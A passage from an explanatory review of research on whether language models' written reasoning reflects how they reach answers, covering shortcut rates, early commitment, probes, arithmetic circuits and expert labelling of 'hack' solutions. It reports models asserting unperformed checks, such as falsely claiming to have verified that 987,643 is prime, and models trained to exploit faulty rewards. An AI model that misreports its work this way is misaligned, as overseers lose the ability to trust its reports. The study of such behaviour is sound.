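| DeepSeek V3 | 81 | 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning model) | 172 | 2 |
| Qwen 72B | 41 | 10 |
| QwQ 32B (reasoning model) | 115 | 1 |

The rates are 18.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking and 4.4% with it. Arcuschin and colleagues seem to have swapped the totals for Qwen 72B and QwQ 32B. They give rates of 8.7% and 2.4%, which equal 10/115 and 1/41. With the totals in the table, the rates would be 24% and 0.9%. In all three families, the reasoning model had the lower rate.

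Looking for shortcuts only in correct answers misses many of them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made 26 new attempts at the 13 problems where it had previously taken a shortcut. It took a shortcut in 17 of these attempts, and only 5 of those 17 reached the right answer.

A step can be illogical and still faithfully describe how the model reached its answer. If Claude did try one case and guess the rest, its text describes that process fairly well, except for the claim of careful examination. Arcuschin and colleagues think the strongest models are aware of their errors. Their evidence is that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when it judged its own solutions in separate conversations, found an illogical step in all 13 correct solutions where the researchers had confirmed a shortcut. But it also found an illogical step in 40 of its 56 other correct solutions, where they had confirmed none. The Putnam results are stronger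 evidence that the written arguments fail to support the answers than that the models concealed how they reached them.

Arcuschin and colleagues searched for cases where models silently correct mistakes in their written steps. They report the result as negative, because the models had probably memorized the answers in the cases the search found. But Barez and colleagues also credit the study with showing that models make such corrections.

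### When does the answer stop changing?

Other researchers study when a model's answer becomes fixed. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short and made models answer immediately. According to the summary in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026), this often left the answer unchanged, especially for larger models.

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, repeated the cut after every sentence:

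1. Let the model write its whole chain of thought, and divide it into n sentences.
2. Keep only the first i sentences, end the reasoning there, and add the opening words of an answer.
3. Record the answer Aᵢ that the model gives. A₀ is its answer with no reasoning at all.
4. Find the last point at which Aᵢ differs from Aᵢ₊₁. The answer is fixed from sentence i + 1 onward.

Suppose a model solves x² + 3x − 40 = 0 in five sentences, and its forced answers before the first sentence and after each one are 8, 8, 5, 8, 5, 5. It first gives its final answer, 5, after sentence 2, but the answer becomes fixed only after sentence 4. Researchers can find when the answer becomes fixed for many problems, then plot the share of answers already fixed against the share of the text written. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) also distinguishes between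 an available answer and a stable one.

This distinction affects how much reasoning is counted as coming after the commitment. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) reports that 41–52% of reasoning tokens come after a model has "committed" to its answer, but it counts the model as committed from the first forced answer that matches the final one. In the example, that would be at sentence 2, even though the model would have answered 8 if stopped after sentence 3.

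Datta and colleagues found that, after they smoothed out brief changes, forced answers changed in only 32% of queries to the small model Qwen3-4B. That average depends heavily on the mix of tasks. Without smoothing, the answer changed at least once as the model wrote on 2% of questions about which software tool to use, 41% of multiple-choice questions and 81% of math problems with numerical answers.

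An answer that settles early can still be wrong. In *Concise-9B* (2026), traces with correct final answers had 65–67% of their thinking after the answer settled, and traces with wrong ones had 59%. A model can apparently spend a long time checking a wrong answer without changing it.

### Recall questions and multi-step questions

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared forced answers with two other ways of predicting a model's final answer from part of its chain of thought. They trained probes, which are small classifiers that take the model's internal activations as input. They also gave the partial text to another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked it to name an answer only if the text had indicated one.

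They tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B on two sets of multiple-choice questions. On MMLU-Redux, which mostly requires recall, probes and forced answers predicted the final answer well from the start, and the text reader matched them only later. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions that take several steps, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually.

Boppana and colleagues compared the two sets by measuring how quickly each method's accuracy rose over the chain of thought and taking the difference between the probe and the text reader. A difference near 0 means the text revealed the answer about as fast as the activations did. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the multi-step ones. GPT-OSS showed a weaker contrast, with differences of 0.435 and 0.227.

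One recall question asked what "New World Order" meant. The probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's final answer with over 90% confidence before the model had written anything, yet the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On a question about Python, the probe at first predicted an answer that fits Python 2. The model then wrote that the question was about Python 3, and its text and the probe's prediction changed at about the same time.

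Boppana and colleagues call reasoning like that in the "New World Order" example performative, but their test can't show the pretense that word suggests. The text reader was told to wait until the text indicated an answer, so its delay shows that the model had not yet written its answer down. The model need not have been pretending, because a model can discuss four options without writing anything false about them.

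Some of the text did reflect uncertainty. Boppana and colleagues singled out responses in which the probe was at least 90% confident throughout (215 of 522 on the recall questions). DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, reconsidered or announced a realization in 2.0% of steps in these responses, compared with 4.5% in the others. However, these remarks did not reliably appear near the points where the probe's prediction shifted.

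### Does early commitment reveal a shortcut?

Zhang and colleagues used early commitment to detect the shortcuts they had induced with hints and a faulty reward. After each step of a chain of thought, they had the model begin an answer and calculated the entropy of its next-token probabilities:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

One study treated low entropy as high confidence, because entropy is low when the model gives nearly all the probability to one token. It then measured the area under the confidence curve over the whole chain of thought, where a larger area suggests a shortcut. A model whose confidence is 0.9 at four evenly spaced points averages 0.9, while one whose confidence rises through 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 averages about 0.53.

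AUROC measures how well the scores separate shortcuts from faithful solutions. It is the probability that a randomly chosen shortcut scores higher than a randomly chosen faithful solution, so guessing gives 0.5. The table shows the AUROC for the small model Qwen2.5-3B.

| How the shortcut arose | Math | Code |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt attributed the correct answer to a professor | 0.78 | 0.64 |
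| The model learned to use a correct answer placed in the prompt without explanation | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| The model learned to exploit a faulty reward | Over 0.90 | 0.77 |

On math, the method also did better than GPT-4o reading the text. But Zhang and colleagues chose challenging math problems, where an early answer is more suspicious. In *Reasoning Theater*, DeepSeek-R1 was confident from start to finish in 41% of its responses to recall questions, with no hint or faulty reward involved. A detector based on early confidence would probably flag many of those responses too.

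A model that commits to an answer early may have guessed it, recalled it, or worked it out validly before writing anything. For the quadratic, it could factor the left-hand side into (x + 8)(x − 5) within its layers, and a forced answer of 5 would look the same as a guess. Models do some calculations internally. Barez and colleagues cite a study in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by a method that it left out of its explanation.

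The later steps may also be a useful check. Timing tests count everything after the answer's last change as unnecessary, including checks that confirm the answer, even though nobody knows in advance which checks will find a mistake. Still, when Datta and colleagues used a probe to decide when to stop Qwen3-4B, they saved 500 tokens per query and accuracy fell by less than 2%, so the omitted text corrected few mistakes. Early commitment is good evidence that the model didn't need the later text to arrive at its answer, but much weaker evidence that it used a shortcut.

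### Should anyone read the text as thought?

*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) argues that people should not treat the steps a model writes as a record of its thought. The main evidence comes from small models that the researchers trained to find paths through mazes. Each training example included a maze, a record of how A*, a standard search algorithm, had solved it, and the path. Because A* has exact rules, a program could check every record the models wrote. Whether a record was valid was only loosely related to whether the path was correct.

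They then trained models on records swapped between mazes, so that each record was unrelated to the maze it was paired with. These models found paths as well as or better than those trained on correct records. Accuracy dipped only when the training data mixed correct and swapped records. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that the models need a consistent pattern to fit, whether or not it means anything.

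In one reported experiment, people saw answers they could not check themselves. Showing them the model's reasoning made them more likely to accept an answer, whether or not it was correct. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) concludes that relying on such text for safety monitoring is unwise without better evidence that it corresponds to the model's internal computation.

The maze experiments prove that text can help a model without being meaningful, but not that a language model trained on billions of human sentences ignores what its text means. Kambhampati and colleagues limit their claim to what users can learn from reading the text and do not object to research on how it helps the model.

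Researchers often alter written steps to see which ones affect the answer, but Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, found a serious flaw in this method. Corrupting the last third of solutions to grade-school math problems lowered a small model's accuracy by 76 percentage points, but by only 4 points when Garcia first removed the line stating the answer, because the model had mostly been copying that line. When correct steps ended in a wrong answer line, models with 3 to 7 billion parameters gave that wrong answer 63–100% of the time, but one with 32 billion did so only about 1% of the time.

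Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, avoided this problem by removing every step that gave the answer away. They kept only math problems that a model solved with reasoning but got wrong at least four times out of five without it. They cut off each chain of thought as soon as it was enough to produce the answer, then deleted steps for as long as the model could still answer correctly at least four times out of five. On average, 18–31% of the steps remained. The model couldn't solve these problems reliably without written steps but could with a small set of them, so its answers to these problems did depend on the text.

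But Gemini 2.5 Pro had trouble telling which steps were necessary from reading them. When it chose the order in which to delete steps, 31–43% of them were left, compared with 22–33% when they were deleted in random order. When it classified individual steps as necessary or removable, it was right at most 60% of the time, while probes on the activations of the model that wrote the steps were right at least 80% of the time. These results support Kambhampati and colleagues' warning about reading the text, but they also count against the idea that the text plays no role in producing the answer.

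## What do a model's internal activations show?

Internal activations are the numbers a model computes while predicting its next token. They show that some models do arithmetic by combining many rough rules, and that a model can also compute successive intermediate results without writing them down. Most of this evidence comes from short problems and from small or older models.

The probes in the previous section predicted a model's answer from its activations. A probe can show that the activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it. To test that, researchers change an activation and see whether the answer changes.

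### Finding a circuit

A circuit is a small set of a model's components that together perform a particular task. The components include attention heads, which copy information from one token's position to another, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform the information at each position. An MLP contains thousands of neurons, and the activation of each neuron is a single number.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for the circuits that four language models use for simple arithmetic. Their main example was "226 − 68 =", which Llama 3 8B correctly completes with 158. They tested each component by activation patching:

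1. Run the model on another problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and save its activations.
2. Run the model on "226 − 68 =", but replace one component's activation with the saved one.
3. Check whether 158 has become less likely and 38, the answer to the other problem, more likely.

They measured the effect of each replacement as

E = ½ [(P\*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P\*(158)) / P\*(158)]

where P is a probability before the replacement and P\* is the same probability after it. Suppose a replacement raises the probability of 38 from 0.01 to 0.03 and lowers that of 158 from 0.80 to 0.40. The two terms are 2 and 1, so E is 1.5. A rise of 2 percentage points counts for twice as much here as a fall of 40, because the formula uses relative changes. Another formula could easily rank the components differently. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation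 Patching* (2026) likewise notes that the interpretation of patching depends heavily on the metric.

### Many rough rules for one answer

In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copied the two numbers and the operation to the last position. MLPs in the second half of the network then raised the score of the correct answer. Nikankin and colleagues checked this circuit by replacing all activations outside it with averages. The circuit scored 0.96 on a scale where the full model scores 1 and a model with every component averaged scores 0.

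The paper calls this score faithfulness, though it has nothing to do with written reasoning, and concludes that the circuit accounts for 96% of the model's performance. Unlike accuracy, the score can be high even when the model answers incorrectly, because it depends on how close the correct answer comes to the highest-scoring token.

Within the important MLPs, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to keep this score high. Nikankin and colleagues plotted how active each neuron was for different pairs of numbers, and many of the plots had simple patterns. One neuron was most active on subtraction problems with answers between 150 and 180, and it raised the model's scores for numbers in that range. Others responded when one of the two numbers was even or lay in a certain range. They call each of these patterns a heuristic.

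Such rules can together select one answer even when no single rule does. In a simplified example, one neuron adds a point to every number from 150 to 180, another to every number from 140 to 160, and a third to every number ending in 8. Only 158 gets three points.

A program matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one heuristic type. Nikankin and colleagues then switched off all the neurons of one type at a time. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that fitted the heuristic, and by less on other problems. It probably didn't fall further because several other heuristics also supported each answer. When they switched off 25 neurons per layer whose heuristics fitted the problem in Pythia-6.9B, accuracy fell close to zero at every training stage they tested.

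This is good evidence that the neurons matter and that their patterns help predict when they matter, but weaker evidence that the patterns fully describe them. The researchers chose the types by looking at the plots, and counted a neuron as a match if its overlap with a type passed 0.6. They also note that these models process a number such as 226 as one token. Column addition needs separate digits, so a model that processes one digit at a time might work differently.

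### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In 2025, Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Its researchers trained a second network to imitate the model's MLPs using features, which are patterns of activity that are easier to interpret than single neurons. They found two main paths to the answer:

- An approximate path combined "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get a sum near 92.
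- A last-digit path combined a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 to get a sum ending in 5.

Together, the paths gave 95. To test them, the researchers reversed the activity of particular features. When they reversed the feature for a final 6, the approximate path stayed mostly intact and the model answered 98, as expected if it had added 9 to itself to get the last digit. When they reversed the feature for a final 9, the model answered 91, although adding 6 to itself would suggest 92. The paths seem to be real, but the account of them is incomplete.

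The last-digit feature also worked outside arithmetic problems. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped the model predict the year 1995. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding two numbers that end in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The last-digit feature is therefore a reusable rule, not just a memorized answer to 36 + 59.

When asked how it got 95, Claude wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. Barez and colleagues treat this explanation as incomplete but not false. That seems generous, because the traced circuit computed the tens digit from an approximate sum, not by carrying a 1. Claude wrote the explanation after giving its answer, so it resembles a person's later account of a choice more than thinking aloud. It is therefore poor evidence about chains of thought that a model writes before answering.

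### Several steps without writing

A sum such as 36 + 59 needs little intermediate work. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, studied longer calculations. They trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch to answer problems like

a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b, c = ?

without writing the values of a and b. The training problems had one to five steps, and the numbers wrapped around at 23 to keep them small.

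When the equations always came in the order needed to solve them, the model correctly answered every new problem of up to five steps. It also correctly answered 99% of six-step problems and nearly 90% of seven-step ones, although it had never trained on problems of those lengths.

Lin and colleagues used activation patching to test whether the model computed the intermediate values. In one test, they changed a = 4 + 6, d = a + 5 to a = 4 + 1, d = a + 10. The value of a changes, but d is 15 in both cases. Inserting activations from the altered problem at the first two steps affected the answer, but inserting them later had little effect. This fits a model that works out d and then uses only that value. When they prevented each token from using information from the previous step, the model could no longer solve the problems. Both results suggest that the model calculates step by step.

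They then trained a model on the same kind of problems with the equations shuffled. The model did well only on problems without an equation that subtracts a variable, such as b = 3 − a. The table shows its accuracy on five-step problems.

| Equations that subtract a variable | Equations in solving order | Equations in random order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 90% |
| 1 | 20% | 9% |
| 2 | 4% | 3% |
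| 3 | 5% | 2% |
| 4 | 3% | 2% |

Lin and colleagues think the model learned to combine the numbers directly, without working out the variables. For the problem above, 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 gives the right answer, 9, and the order of the equations doesn't matter. If the second equation is instead b = 3 − a, the answer is 4 + 3 − 6 − 2. The 6 and the 2 have changed sign, so copying the signs from the equations gives the wrong answer.

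The model trained on ordered equations lost little accuracy when problems included more subtractions of a variable, so the shortcut is a better explanation than the difficulty of such subtractions. The ordered model also had an advantage because each equation used the result just before it, so the model never had to search for a variable. Lin and colleagues count this as a shortcut too. But if the model computed each result from the one before, it was also deducing, though perhaps in a way that works only when the equations are in order.

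Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern in four large models, which had to answer without written steps. GPT-4o's accuracy on three-step problems fell from nearly 100% to about 30% when two equations subtracted a variable. It did better on nine-step problems without such equations, so the number of steps can't explain the fall. But Lin and colleagues didn't examine these models' activations, so the evidence that the models used the same shortcut is indirect.

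### Factual questions with a hidden middle step

Silent reasoning can also combine facts. A model could name the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born by recalling that she was born in 1984 and that the United States hosted the Games that year. But it could also give the same answer just because she is American. Researchers who want to measure two-step reasoning therefore have to exclude questions that a model could answer without the middle step.

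One solution is to teach the model invented facts that it can't have seen combined. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) did this with models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. The models failed to combine two invented facts, but could combine an invented fact with one they already knew.

In *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) offer a possible explanation. They trained small models from scratch on invented facts and two-step questions, and tested them throughout training. The models first memorized their training data. Later they could answer new two-step questions built from facts that had already appeared in other two-step questions. Finally, they could use a fact they had seen only on its own as the first step, but they could use a fact as the second step only if they had seen it in that role during training.

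A probe can mislead because it can find a fact in the activations that the model fails to use. Even during memorization, Ye and colleagues could read the middle fact from the activations 92% of the time when it came from facts used in the two-step training questions. Yet the models could barely answer new questions. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites similar findings in larger models, whose later layers often fail to use a middle fact that earlier layers retrieved correctly.

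Ye and colleagues therefore used a stricter test. Suppose one question asks for the birthplace of Ann's boss and another asks for the age of Bob's teacher. They would move the activation that seems to represent Ann's boss into the second question. If the model then gives the age of Ann's boss, the activation represents that person in a form the model can use elsewhere. The transfer worked mainly in the middle layers, and only after the models had learned to answer new questions.

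*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions whether large models find the first fact in earlier layers and the second in later ones.

Ordinary training may teach this skill only slowly. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gave models three people's birth years, told them who was born in the same year as whom, and asked for a birth year that they could work out only by combining the two. Guessing would be right 33.3% of the time. Transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, were right only about 50% of the time, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of background text.

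The strongest models do much better. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, asked models questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-step questions correctly. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of them correctly and 34% of the three-step questions, but no model did much better than chance with four steps. Greenblatt designed the questions so that always giving the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time. The Gemini figures are less certain than the others because Greenblatt had to use a workaround for the model's lack of a setting to turn reasoning off.

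Gemini 3 Pro's 60% also depended on meaningless extra text, the numbers from 1 to 300, placed after the question. Without it, the model scored 46%. The extra tokens probably help by allowing more computation. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* reports another large improvement, including on questions its author had just made up. One suggested cause is looping, in which a model passes information through the same layers more than once. These results show that silent multi-step reasoning has improved, but they are based on the models' answers and don't identify the circuits involved.

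### Can rough rules make an exact method?

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorized answers. But many neurons together might guarantee the right answer even if no single neuron can.

The two paths for 36 + 59, one estimating the sum and the other finding its last digit, show how this could work. Numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart, so if the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum, the true sum is the closest number to the estimate with the correct last digit. With an estimate of 92 and a last digit of 5, the nearest candidates are 85 and 95, which are 7 and 3 away, so the answer is 95. Neither path is enough alone, because the estimate is usually wrong and the last digit leaves many possible sums.

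Claude's estimates may not always be close enough to give the right answer. If an estimate drifted to 89, the closest number ending in 5 would be 85. Forgetting to carry the 1 also gives 85, so that mistake wouldn't show which method the model had used. Nikankin and colleagues found that when Llama 3 8B made arithmetic mistakes, enough heuristics matched the problem, but they added slightly less to the correct answer's score than on problems it got right. Its bag of heuristics therefore only approximates arithmetic.

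A method can also be unreliable even when its parts are exact. The model trained on shuffled equations may have added and subtracted the numbers perfectly, but its way of combining them failed when an equation subtracted a variable.

Researchers therefore can't tell from the labels on individual neurons whether a whole method is a heuristic. They need to know which problems the method solves and why it works on them. The right level of description also depends on the purpose. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that circuits are only one way to describe a network, and that researchers in the 1990s described some networks as automata. Barez and colleagues count a simplified explanation as faithful if it describes the important causes correctly, even if it leaves out some internal computations. By that standard, Claude could have faithfully explained how it added 36 and 59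 by writing that it estimated the sum and found the last digit separately, without mentioning any features.

### Should we call such a system a reasoner?

Kempt and Lavie (2026) argue in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* that imitating a reasoning process can itself be a form of reasoning, at least in reasoning models. These models solve problems that people solve by reasoning, and they do it by writing out possible steps, testing them and revising them. Kempt and Lavie consider this form of reasoning brittle because the models lack common sense and experience of the world.

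Felin and Holweg argued in 2024 that turning inputs into outputs is computation and not reasoning. In their view, people can rule some things out as impossible because they have theories about what causes what. They argue that a system that learns only from data has no such theories and can't perform strict deductions. Kempt and Lavie reply that models can correct themselves, which suggests a greater capacity than the objection allows.

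The objection is more convincing about common sense than about deduction. A missing causal theory could explain why a model recommends walking to the car wash. But a model needs no theory of the world to infer that Ann had to be at the concert because she wasn't in the museum. The small model trained only on ordered equations still appears to have computed each result from the one before.

Critics can also argue from the circuit evidence that a model may have a collection of local rules and no general procedure. This is a serious objection to saying that a model understands arithmetic because it can add, but it applies only to particular skills in particular models. For example, two copies of the same small network learned different methods because one trained on ordered equations and the other on shuffled ones, so knowing the type of network would not have been enough to tell whether they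 reason.

### Circuits in long solutions

The circuits described above explain how a model produces a single short answer. A complete explanation of a reasoning model's 5,000-token solution would have to cover the computation for each token and how it depends on the earlier text.

Researchers have begun to use internal activations to study written reasoning, but mostly in pieces. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), Dutta and colleagues found in 2024 that models processing a chain of thought used a shortcut and followed the written steps at the same time, with the two routes joining in later layers. If that is common, the question of which route a model used may have no single answer. The same paper describes circuit tracing as labor-intensive and limited to individual examples. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026)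 adds that tracing full circuits through long chains of thought requires a lot of computation.

Nobody appears to have published a circuit for a complete long solution by one of the strongest models. This is a large gap, because most of the gains since GPT-4 have come from reasoning that models write down, according to Redwood Research. Its *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* found that GPT-5.5, answering without written reasoning, had a 50% success rate on questions that take people about three minutes. Some of those questions test recall, so this is an imperfect measure of reasoning.

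## Why is it hard to label a solution as a shortcut?

Labeling a solution as a shortcut is hard because the text alone often doesn't give annotators enough information. They also need to know what the problem tests, how much a solver at that level may leave out, and whether the solver did the work that the text describes. The labels also depend on how much text gets one label and what rules go into the codebook, which researchers decide before annotation begins.

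### How much text should get one label?

Ren and colleagues gave each solution a single label, hack or clean, but many solutions mix shortcuts with step-by-step deduction. One of their problems asks for the shape of a hanging elastic rope whose natural length is zero. The model started to analyze the tension, got stuck, recalled that the answer is a parabola, and added two lines of justification. Ren and colleagues label the whole solution a hack because their definition requires only one shortcut at an essential step.

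That rule lets small errors of judgment add up. Suppose a clean solution has five essential steps, and an annotator has a 5% chance of wrongly seeing a shortcut in each. If these errors are independent, the chance of mislabeling the solution is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

Other researchers label smaller pieces. Datta and colleagues use the working assumption that each sentence is one unit of reasoning. *Seeing Is Not Knowing* (2026), a study of how models infer mental health from young people's online conversations, gives each sentence a primary label and adds a secondary one if the sentence explicitly does something else too. *Reasoning Patterns for Efficient AI Coding* (2026) divides the text into continuous passages and gives each exactly one label, so a passage that does two things must be split or labeled for only one of them.

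Smaller units take much more work to label. In *Does More Thinking Pay Off?* (2026), another study of coding, two annotators labeled all 3,943 segments from 104 chains of thought. The researchers left out the longest chains to keep the task manageable. Small units also lose context, so a sentence such as "so x = 5" could be the end of a derivation or a guess. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025), which labels broader episodes, treats its approach as complementary to a scheme with 28 detailed categories.

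Labelers can agree on how many steps a solution has and still disagree on how to label them. In *Creativity or Brute Force?*, Han, Dai and colleagues (2025) had two models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, divide the same 28 human solutions to math brainteasers into steps and label each step "creative" or "rudimentary". Both models divided the solutions into an average of 7.8 steps, but o3 labeled an average of 2.1 steps per solution creative, while R1 labeled 3.9.

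In one of the brainteasers, the solver must find an eight-digit prime made from two each of the digits 1, 3, 7 and 9. Its reverse must also be prime, and so must every pair of neighboring digits, read in either direction. An early step is to discard pairs such as 19, because 91 is not prime. R1 labeled this step creative, and o3 labeled it rudimentary. R1 also labeled the statement of the final answer creative. Han and colleagues agree with o3's label, and suspect that R1 treated steps that made progress as if they were original ideas.

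### What should the codebook say?

*Does More Thinking Pay Off?* developed a codebook, tested it on eight new chains of thought, and stopped revising it before the main labeling began so that the rules wouldn't change halfway through. But the trial texts had only about 12 segments each, compared with 38 in the main sample, so the trial may have missed problems that arise in longer texts.

Ren and colleagues also used a model judge and revised its instructions by studying cases where it disagreed with human experts. The table shows some of the resulting rules in pairs.

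| Counts as a shortcut | Does not count as a shortcut |
|---|---|
| Skipping required work, even openly | Giving an estimate and saying that it is one |
| Citing an equation from a paper where the problem calls for deriving it | Using an approximation that is standard in the field |
| Asserting an unsupported claim that only looks like an honest error | Making an honest error |
| Dismissing a failed check, for example as rounding | Testing candidates after working through the data |

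Annotators still have to use a lot of judgment to apply these rules. One solution assumed that "the key inequality holds for general n". The solver stated this assumption openly, so an annotator might compare it to a declared estimate, but Ren and colleagues count it as skipped work. To apply the rule to a new problem, an annotator has to know which work the problem requires.

A codebook also needs a rule for doubtful cases. Zhang and colleagues let a model judge answer "genuine", "shortcut" or "unclear", and counted "unclear" as a shortcut, which raises the measured rate of shortcuts. Ren and colleagues did the opposite when one of their three judges had written the solution and so couldn't vote. The other two both had to call the solution a hack, so a split vote counted as clean, which lowers the measured rate.

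Some solutions are hard to label even when we know how the solver reached them. Models can often answer multiple-choice questions from the options alone. *BenchMarker* (2026) treats this as a problem if the model exploits a cue in the options, but as fairly harmless if the model infers the question and answers it. To tell the two apart, the paper has models answer from the options and then guess the missing question.

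*Reasoning Patterns for Efficient AI Coding*, the coding study with one label per passage, also judges each chain of thought as a whole. It lists unnecessary detours, logical inconsistencies and unsupported transitions as flaws that can accompany a correct answer. A detour is extra work, so a chain of thought can be labeled "invalid" under such a scheme without containing a shortcut.

### How much can a solution leave out?

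Every solution omits something. A solver using the quadratic formula can write √169 = 13 without showing the calculation. In a university physics problem, the solver could also just write "the positive root is 5", but on a school test about quadratics, that line would skip everything the problem tests. One of Ren and colleagues' rules is therefore that the standard of rigor must match the level of the problem. The rule is sensible, but it means that no fixed list of permitted omissions will work for every problem.

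Omitted steps can also hide the method. In one of Han and colleagues' brainteasers, Sandy and Sue each have a whole number of dollars, at most a million. If Sue gives Sandy a certain amount, they have the same amount of money. If Sandy gives Sue that amount instead, Sue has twice as much as Sandy. Moving the first digit of Sue's number to the end gives Sandy's number.

o3 correctly derived that Sue has 7/5 as much as Sandy. It then wrote that "a direct check" showed the only solution to be $384,615 for Sandy and $538,461 for Sue. Han and colleagues describe this as checking all possible values, but the printed response shows no search. The model could have searched, recalled the numbers, or used algebra that it didn't write down.

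They contrast it with a response to a prompt that discouraged brute force. Here the model wrote Sue's number as d × 10ⁿ⁻¹ + R, where d is the first digit, n is the number of digits and R is the rest. Sandy's number is then 10R + d, and the 7/5 ratio gives

65R = d(5 × 10ⁿ⁻¹ − 7)

The model then went straight to n = 6 and d = 5, which give R = 38,461. This is a real insight and makes the search much smaller, but the response doesn't explain why other values of n fail. (They fail because 5 × 10ⁿ⁻¹ − 7 must be a multiple of 13, and for numbers up to a million this happens only when n = 6.) Both responses therefore contain a derivation followed by a gap, and an annotator has to decide how much each gap matters.

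### Text that looks like a derivation

Models often fill such gaps with confident phrases. Han and colleagues found that o3 called results "well-known", claimed that detailed checking proved an answer unique, or gave an answer before its reasoning was complete. They tried to correct these behaviors with extra instructions, using 20 examples. Telling the model to list and rule out every alternative made it justify its steps, but could also encourage needless brute force. An instruction that removes one kind of shortcut can therefore produce a solution that gets a different unfavorable label.

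In an example from Ren and colleagues, a model claimed to have exhaustively checked that 987,643 was prime. An early version of the judge accepted the claim, but a human expert did the arithmetic and found that the number equals 23² × 1,867. Dividing it by each prime in order would have revealed the factor 23 on the ninth try.

Ren and colleagues conclude that their judge mostly assessed whether a solution looked like a derivation, while the experts checked whether the solver had carried out the important steps. In mathematics, the judge missed unproven claims and false reports of checks. In physics, it accepted formulas that the solver had asserted or cited at the step the problem was testing. In chemistry, it wrongly counted checking a remembered answer as analysis.

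It also made the opposite mistake, treating honest errors as fabrications, standard approximations as attempts to solve an easier problem, and complete case analyses as brute force.

### How experts labeled 300 solutions

To get labels they could compare with the judge's, Ren and colleagues followed these steps:

1. Have GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solve hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry.
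2. Run the early judge on the solutions, and use its verdicts to choose 107 that it called hacks and 193 that it called clean. A purely random sample might have contained too few hacks to study.
3. Shuffle the solutions and give each one to a single expert with a PhD in the subject, who doesn't see the judge's verdict.
4. Have the expert follow written guidelines, label the solution as hack or clean, and choose a category of shortcut.
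5. Have the experts review their own labels and correct any errors.

The 21 experts each labeled about 14 solutions on average. Their knowledge is a major strength of the study, since many of the problems are too hard for a typical annotator to check. The weakness is that only one expert labeled each solution. Reviewing their own labels helps experts catch slips, but an expert who is stricter than the others will probably be just as strict the second time. A label may reflect the expert's personal standard as much as the solution, and the two can't be separated using the study's data.

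### Why the judge and the experts still disagreed

The final judge used the revised instructions and combined the votes of several models. Ren and colleagues report how it did on 293 of the 300 solutions. It missed 40 of the 103 that experts had called hacks, and wrongly flagged 32 of the 190 that experts had called clean. Ren and colleagues give three sources for these and earlier errors.

Some of the judge's errors came from relying on surface patterns. It gave too much credit to text that resembled a derivation, or excused a skipped step because the solver had admitted skipping it. Ren and colleagues report that the revised instructions fixed this kind of error and improved the results in mathematics.

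A judge can miss a hack because it can't redo the work. To spot some hacks, it has to calculate the composition of rival compounds, verify a coefficient, or check that a physical law applies. Better instructions don't help a judge that can't do this. Ren and colleagues think such errors dominate in physics and chemistry, and suggest giving judges tools and web access. A calculator would have been enough to expose the false claim about 987,643.

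The standard for what counts as a shortcut is sometimes unclear. The experts marked some solutions as borderline, and more knowledge of chemistry or physics wouldn't necessarily settle these cases, because the doubt is about what the problem should require.

The judge missed 24% of the expert-labeled hacks in mathematics, 42% in physics and 56% in chemistry. It may have lacked the knowledge to redo the work, but the higher miss rate in chemistry could also arise if the chemistry experts applied less consistent standards. A second expert's labels would help distinguish these explanations.

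The experts also found that about 3% of the sampled problems were defective, with wrong reference answers or conditions that no answer could satisfy. In two cases, the early judge flagged a solution because the model's maneuvering seemed suspicious, but the problem was impossible. When the reference answer is wrong, a sound solution is marked incorrect, and any solution that matches the reference must contain a mistake or a guess.

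### Why not just check each step?

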